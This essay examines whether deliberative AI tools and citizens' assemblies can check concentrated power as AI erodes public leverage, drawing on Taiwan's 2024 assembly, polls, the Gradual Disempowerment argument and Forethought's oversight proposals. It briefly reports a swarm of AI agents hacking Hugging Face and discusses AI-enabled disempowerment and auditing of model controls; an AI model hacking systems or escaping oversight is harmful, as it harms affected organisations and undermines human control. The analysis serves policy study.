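Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, commissioned an assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. A Taiwanese university organised it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which describes it in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. According to the ministry's report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers, received 1,760 valid replies, and brought 447 people together online on 23 March 2024. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, talked in groups of about ten, and put questions to eight experts. They answered the same questionnaire before and after.

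| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Independent civic group to oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
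| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Deliberation mostly made people a little more cautious about ideas they already liked, but disclosure of algorithms lost a third of its supporters. An ordinary poll would have shown overwhelming support for a measure that many people abandoned after a few hours' thought. However, the first two rows show that large majorities gave primary responsibility both to the government and to the platforms. Participants never had to choose between the two, although this was the central question.

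The assembly was also less representative than its sponsor suggests. When archive.tw asked whether some groups had been hard to bring in, Tang answered "Not at all" and mentioned the outlying islands. According to the ministry's report, nobody from the outlying Kinmen and Matsu region took part, and 88% of participants had at least a college degree.

Tang presented the assembly's results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April, in a session the ministry published as *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. In May the ministry stated in *Minister of Digital Affairs Audrey Tang Attended the Copenhagen Democracy Summit* (2024) that the assembly's consensus had become Articles 30 to 32 of a draft anti-fraud law. The draft barred platforms from carrying fraudulent advertisements and required them to label advertisements that used deepfakes of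 real people. The legislature passed the law in July, four months after the assembly met, which is some evidence that democratic processes can sometimes keep pace with AI.

How much of this the assembly caused is less clear. The survey questions in the ministry's report covered AI-generated content, misinformation and platform standards, but not scam advertisements, and support for regulation was about as high before the discussion as after it. The government might have passed much the same law without consulting anyone. Tang says deepfake advertisements have since almost disappeared from Taiwan, which would be impressive if independent figures confirmed it.

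Unlike the two company consultations, this one ended with a decision by elected legislators, and the result bound companies that had not volunteered. But the ministry chose the subject, and the public broadly supported what the government was already moving to do. The case is much stronger evidence that a state can use public support against foreign platforms than that an assembly can restrain the state that convened it.

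### Consultation without power

Companies have run several other trials. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme selected ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to prototype ways of consulting the public, but Landemore, who advised it, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta and Stanford held an online forum on bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and a later one on generative AI with 1,545 people in four countries, according to *Science and Technology* from Stanford's CDDRL, a research centre on democracy. Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute, groups free-text opinions into themes and links each theme to the original comments, which partly provides the traceability that critics of AI summaries want.

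Critics call it participation-washing when an institution consults people to make a decision look legitimate but gives them no power over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that short consultations can take the place of lasting accountability, and that participation is often unpaid work that improves somebody else's product. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that powerful institutions can co-opt participation. Governments do this as well as companies. In the essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Sifry and Maniam examine official online platforms in the United States and Singapore and warn that these can engage people without giving them influence.

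The accusation of pretence is only partly fair to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both published their data and methods, and OpenAI admitted that its largely automated process might not confer enough legitimacy. The accusation of powerlessness is much harder to answer, because the participants could not have made either company do anything it did not want to do. A sponsor could change this by committing in advance to accept the results. Tang says that Engaged California, a state programme, has promised to do so, but its subjects so far, wildfire prevention and government efficiency, do not threaten anyone's hold on power.

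Another reply is to take the process away from the companies. Landemore initially proposed, in August 2026, that AI companies start the process by using their chatbots, which reach around a billion people each, to ask the world what AI should be for. Online deliberation and then national and global citizens' assemblies would revise the resulting draft. She accepted that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but defended starting with the companies because nobody else could reach so many people quickly.

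A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, called for a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. They liken the race to build AI to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only for fear that the others will leave first. On this view, companies and governments would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. That trust requires inspection and a witness whom everyone believes. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a competitor, let alone China, but an assembly that represented all of humanity might.

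The argument fails if one side values winning above shared safety. Austin quotes an official at the US Federal Trade Commission as saying "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. A government with that preference will not slow down even if a trustworthy witness tells it that others have.

An independent assembly also needs money and official standing. In her August essay, Landemore looked to governments and the United Nations for both, which would give them influence over the assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing its proposals in 2026, is trying to get citizen deliberation included in the UN's talks on AI governance. Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners cite and governments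 face consequences for violating. She adds that states and companies refusing to take part could lose access to joint research and to favourable deals on chips. But the assembly would depend on other governments and companies to impose those penalties, and it is meant to judge them too.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests a more modest role for an assembly, which could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and later review whether they had acted legitimately. If an assembly had ruled in 2028 that no company may supply the forecasts on which its own merger depends, the president in the Apex story could have cited a public rule against the council's models. The council could still have ignored the rule, but everyone would have known that it had.

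## The case that tools cannot replace lost leverage

In the Apex story, public knowledge that the council had broken a rule would help only if some people could make the council regret it. Hadshar conceded that a strong enough executive might simply ignore the public. Today an executive that does so risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who stay in their barracks. People who expect AI to remove this leverage doubt that better discussion could make up for the loss, since citizens could deliberate well and agree on what they wanted but have no way to get it.

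The most developed version of this argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. It has six premises, none of which assumes that anyone is plotting to take power.

The first claim is that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this. Coffee reaches the shops because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and customers, most of whom also have jobs, have money to spend.

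The second is that people keep these systems on their side by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and his colleagues suspect that being needed matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and armies. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

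The third premise is that both kinds of influence weaken once AI does the work. A strike does little harm to an employer who can run more copies of an AI system, and a boycott does less when households account for a smaller share of spending. Elections may continue, but politicians will increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A government with good enough surveillance could stop protests before they start.

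The fourth premise is that institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The fifth is that trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both legislation and culture. Attempts to help can also do harm, since citizens who live on state payments rely on a state that no longer needs them. The sixth is that if the economy, the state and culture all drift in the same direction, people may permanently lose influence over what happens to them, and perhaps even the ability to feed themselves.

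The history behind the second premise is good evidence that states extended rights when they needed people, but weaker evidence that states withdraw rights when the need ends, which the argument also requires. Qureshi pointed out that pensioners have kept the vote, but they have working relatives, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Nobody has seen what happens when hardly anyone in a country is needed. The last premise is the most speculative, because it assumes that people who still have some influence will fail to use it in time.

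### What the paper says about deliberative tools

Kulveit and his colleagues see a role for such tools. One of them, Deger Turan, lists affiliations with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, which made Talk to the City. The paper recommends faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that could argue for a person's interests in negotiations too fast for people to follow. It also recommends tools for collective bargaining and conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy.

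But it warns that making it easier for people to influence institutions is not enough. A direct democracy would turn public opinion into law even where AI-made culture had shaped that opinion against voters' interests. The paper therefore also proposes limits on AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. It expects these to be stopgaps, because companies will try to get around costly rules and countries that adopt them may fall behind others. It admits that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

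Suppose the staff of a car factory use Polis to agree on a demand for a tenth of the profits. If they build the cars, the owner has to weigh the demand against a strike. But the owner could ignore the same demand if robots built the cars and the staff only greeted visitors, even though Polis had worked equally well.

### Harari on information and Acemoglu on organised workers

Rulers have also needed what people know. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that twentieth-century dictatorships suffered because they tried to bring all information to one place, where a few officials could not process it. Democracies and markets left decisions to many people who knew their own circumstances. AI could remove that handicap by processing enormous amounts of information centrally. A government that could decide well without consulting anyone would have less practical reason to deliberate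 with the public.

The main objection is that central control also suffers from bad information, which more processing does not fix. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that people who fear a government hide what they think, so AI that learns from their words can reinforce the ruler's illusions. This is convincing for opinions but less so for harvests or troop movements, which satellites can measure directly. Harari himself thinks dictators have reason to fear AI. He cites the Roman emperor Tiberius, whose guard commander, Sejanus, gained power by controlling what Tiberius heard. An AI adviser with the same control would weaken the dictator without returning any power to the public.

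In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the gains from technology have spread widely when it created new work for people and when organised groups had enough countervailing power to claim a share. British productivity rose for decades in the early Industrial Revolution while wages barely moved. Ordinary workers did much better later in the nineteenth century, as they formed unions and won the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson see the direction of technology as a choice, so workers who organised now could still push for AI that makes them more useful. On this view, software that helps people organise is more valuable than software that only informs them.

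The economic historian Robert Allen gives organisation less credit. He attributes the long stagnation in wages mainly to a shortage of capital, and their later rise to the investment that ended the shortage. The dispute matters for how much a union can achieve today, but in both explanations employers wanted workers, so neither is a precedent for an economy where employers don't want them.

### What Americans wanted and what the companies signed

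If a lack of public understanding were the main obstacle, governments would be expected to act once people knew what they wanted. American opinion in 2026 seems to test this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were against. It also found that 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A *Wall Street Journal* poll that Austin cites found that 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction.

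People also did not want to leave the matter to the companies. In a survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The institute is an advocacy group, but Quinnipiac also found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The companies and the White House chose the voluntary agreement that Austin describes. On 29 September, a day before Quinnipiac published its results, President Trump and executives from six companies signed it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

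1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

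Sceptics can fairly say that the public told pollsters what it wanted and got only a promise. But comparing the poll with the accord proves less than it seems to. The accord partly matches what people asked for, since it includes independent checks, although nobody can compel a company to accept them. The poll and the accord were also only days apart, too little time for Congress to respond. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that many candidates from both parties were running against AI expansion in the midterm elections, so public opinion was having some effect.

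Polls also measure what people approve of more reliably than what they will vote on. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which most agreed that the public should decide the future of AI, but ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Politicians risk little by disappointing voters on an issue they rank that low. Quinnipiac also found that 69% of respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, but the results do not show how many would give up that lead for safety.

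Majority support for AI regulation depends less on how the question is worded than support for a ban or pause does. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. It also found that support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight wordings.

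People can also want safety tests without understanding how power becomes concentrated. Someone could support every test in the accord and still believe an AI adviser that recommended the Apex merger. The polls therefore do not rule out that better understanding would help.

They also pose a problem for the leverage argument. Americans still had jobs, paid taxes and voted in September 2026, so if they could not get binding rules then, it was not because AI had made people unnecessary. Lobbying, a divided Congress and the low priority of the issue are likelier explanations. Tools might help with the last by turning general unease into a specific demand that legislators could expect to lose votes for ignoring. But if people struggle to get binding rules while they still have leverage, they can expect to do worse without it.

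### Whether there is enough time

Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has written one of the more hopeful replies to it. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, posted in July 2025, he argues that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so a society good enough at reasoning, coordinating and steering its institutions could avoid most of the disasters it might bring on itself. AI could make people much better at all three. He suggests that improving these abilities might deserve higher priority than the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend.

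When a reader objected that the tools would have to arrive before it was too late, Douglas answered that people were using only a fraction of what existing models could do. He also suspects that past a tipping point, a society is capable enough to see that it should invest in becoming more capable. Anything that requires everyone to have an AI model might work with Claude 4, Anthropic's current models when he wrote. International negotiation and oversight of AI companies might need better models, but only a few people would have to use them.

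Douglas concedes that the plan fails if AI progress is really fast. Events in 2026 suggest how slowly institutions can move by comparison. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accord followed in late September, and the first control standards are due in January, so a voluntary system will have taken about six months to get started. On the day OpenAI's president signed the accord, the company announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Taiwan's anti-fraud law took only four months, but the government already wanted it.

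The tipping point is harder to assess. Douglas does not estimate where it is, and a society that has not reached it must invest in the tools before it is wise enough to see why.

Another reader doubted the plan because of the internet's record. The reader wrote that someone in 1980 who heard about both the internet and 2025's language models would have expected the internet to do more for coordination, yet it made things both better and worse. A third reader remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and blamed its decline on companies that learned to maximise engagement. Language models could decline in the same way once companies and governments train them harder for profit and national security.

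Douglas agreed that current models will probably make things both better and worse if nobody intervenes. He said AI might still turn out better than the internet did because the problems are more pressing, the heads of leading AI companies are somewhat worried about causing human extinction, and power over AI is so concentrated that it may be easier to steer. The last reason is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to use the tools against concentrated power, because it relies on the goodwill of the people who hold that power, and executives who sincerely fear extinction may still want to keep control of their companies.

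Elsewhere in the discussion, Douglas says the best version of his plan might have to give people some direct influence and power, not just help them reason and coordinate. He admits he is confused about how central this is. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reason to think it is very central.

### Using leverage while people have it

A supporter of the tools can accept everything the sceptics say about the future and still argue that people have leverage now, which they could use to secure checks that last after the leverage is gone. Norway may be a similar case, having stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. On this view, the tools would need to work only for a limited time, and only on specific laws.

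Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes what those laws might contain. It starts from the sceptics' worry that AI will replace the officials and soldiers who now refuse or delay unlawful orders. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. One proposal is to train government AI systems to follow the law as well as their instructions, so that they would also refuse unlawful orders. Others would limit how many autonomous weapons one person can command, or require several people to authorise their use.

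These rules would replace some of the leverage people stand to lose, which better discussion alone cannot do. But somebody has to make hard decisions about which laws an AI system should follow and how it should judge whether an order breaks them. Whoever controls the system's training could also quietly remove the restriction, so the rules need inspectors who can detect such a change.

That is one reason to give legislatures and courts good AI of their own. Forethought recommends training lawmakers and judges, building custom tools, creating fellowships for technical experts, and reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Agencies would have to log their use of AI, and software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Forethought thinks AI could be easier to audit than human officials, because it writes out its reasoning and leaves records. In the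 Apex story, a committee with its own analysts and a rival company's model could have rerun the council's forecasts. Unlike a citizens' assembly, the committee could also have summoned the executives and withheld the council's budget.

Some of this could happen soon, because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and adding provisions to them is easier than passing separate laws. The only rules specific to autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any time, so a statute would be an improvement.

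Forethought also wants researchers at AI companies to form a coalition against certain uses of AI and to enforce its red lines with boycotts. Members would pledge individually, which avoids antitrust problems. The researchers have leverage because their employers need them badly, as their salaries show. The precedent is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans helped found in 1945 and which supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. But this may be among the first kinds of leverage to disappear, because AI companies are trying to automate research, as Apex did.

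Forethought admits that software for shared understanding and private communication would not stop a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, though it could matter a lot if checks on power eroded slowly. Armies and intelligence agencies keep much of their work secret, and their contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining data, so citizens and the companies may both be unable to see the most dangerous uses of AI.

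Laws also need somebody to enforce them. If a president ignores a court order to hand over the logs, the court depends on officials and soldiers who will side with it, and by then AI systems configured by the president's staff may have replaced many of them. A law can make independent inspection a condition of buying those systems if it passes before agencies install them, but after that it would depend on the president's cooperation.
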